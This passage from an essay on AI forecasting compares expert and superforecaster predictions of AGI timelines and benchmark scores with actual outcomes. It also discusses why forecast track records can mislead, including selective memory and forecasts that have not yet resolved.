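Other experts expect much slower change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050. It defines this as a commercial AI system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Someone who expects automated AI research by 2028 could accept the panel's date only by assuming that automated researchers working around the clock would need two decades to master the remaining non-physical jobs. People who doubt that AI research itself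 will be automated usually point to other obstacles, such as ideas becoming harder to find, as Naam argues, or the weak research decisions in the shadow evaluations.

### Trends against expert opinion

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the clearest to compare with outcomes because the results are numbers. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals, predicted scores for the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, was a rise from about 0.6 to 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. The median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was also almost exactly right. The largest error was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the median forecast was 62% and the best model reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because some forecasters did not extrapolate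 the existing trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did worse on a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. That score required solving only five of the set's 15 problems, but the small sample doesn't easily explain an error of five years.

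The two groups answered different questions over different periods, so their results aren't directly comparable. They suggest that people who follow a trend predict benchmark scores fairly well a year ahead, and that experts often expect too little progress. They don't show that either group can predict when AI will automate research. Among the 421 forecasters, those who expected AI to surpass people at everything by 2030 and those who expected it later did about equally well on the benchmarks, so their benchmark accuracy gives no reason to trust one automation forecast over the other. Although the forecasters predicted benchmark scores fairly well, they expected the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, about half the actual figure.

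The dates in the table also make the experts look worse than they may prove to be. By December 2026, AI can already have beaten a forecast for 2042, but nobody can show before 2042 that the date was too early. *AI 2027* made predictions for 2025, which could already have proved too early or too late. For long forecasts, the record so far will therefore contain more evidence of excessive caution than of excessive optimism. This doesn't explain the mathematical proof that came 24 years early, but it is a good reason not to count unresolved forecasts against the experts.

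The seven rows come from only four groups of forecasters, and their successes and failures are not independent. Progress sped up in 2024, which would have made almost any cautious forecast from 2023 look too slow. If it had slowed down, the researchers' forecasts might now look wise and *AI 2027* reckless. The table also includes only forecasts that people remember, so it would omit any trend forecast that failed badly in 2024 and was forgotten.

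People can also easily remember changing forecasts selectively. If AI replaces human researchers in 2027, they will probably recall the original scenario and forget that one of its authors later forecast automated coding alone for late 2029, while if it happens in 2029, he can point to the later date. A complete public record prevents this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, lists all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Readers can see the misses, but its authors choose and grade the forecasts themselves, so the 48% hit rate may reflect how bold they were as much as how well they foresaw events.
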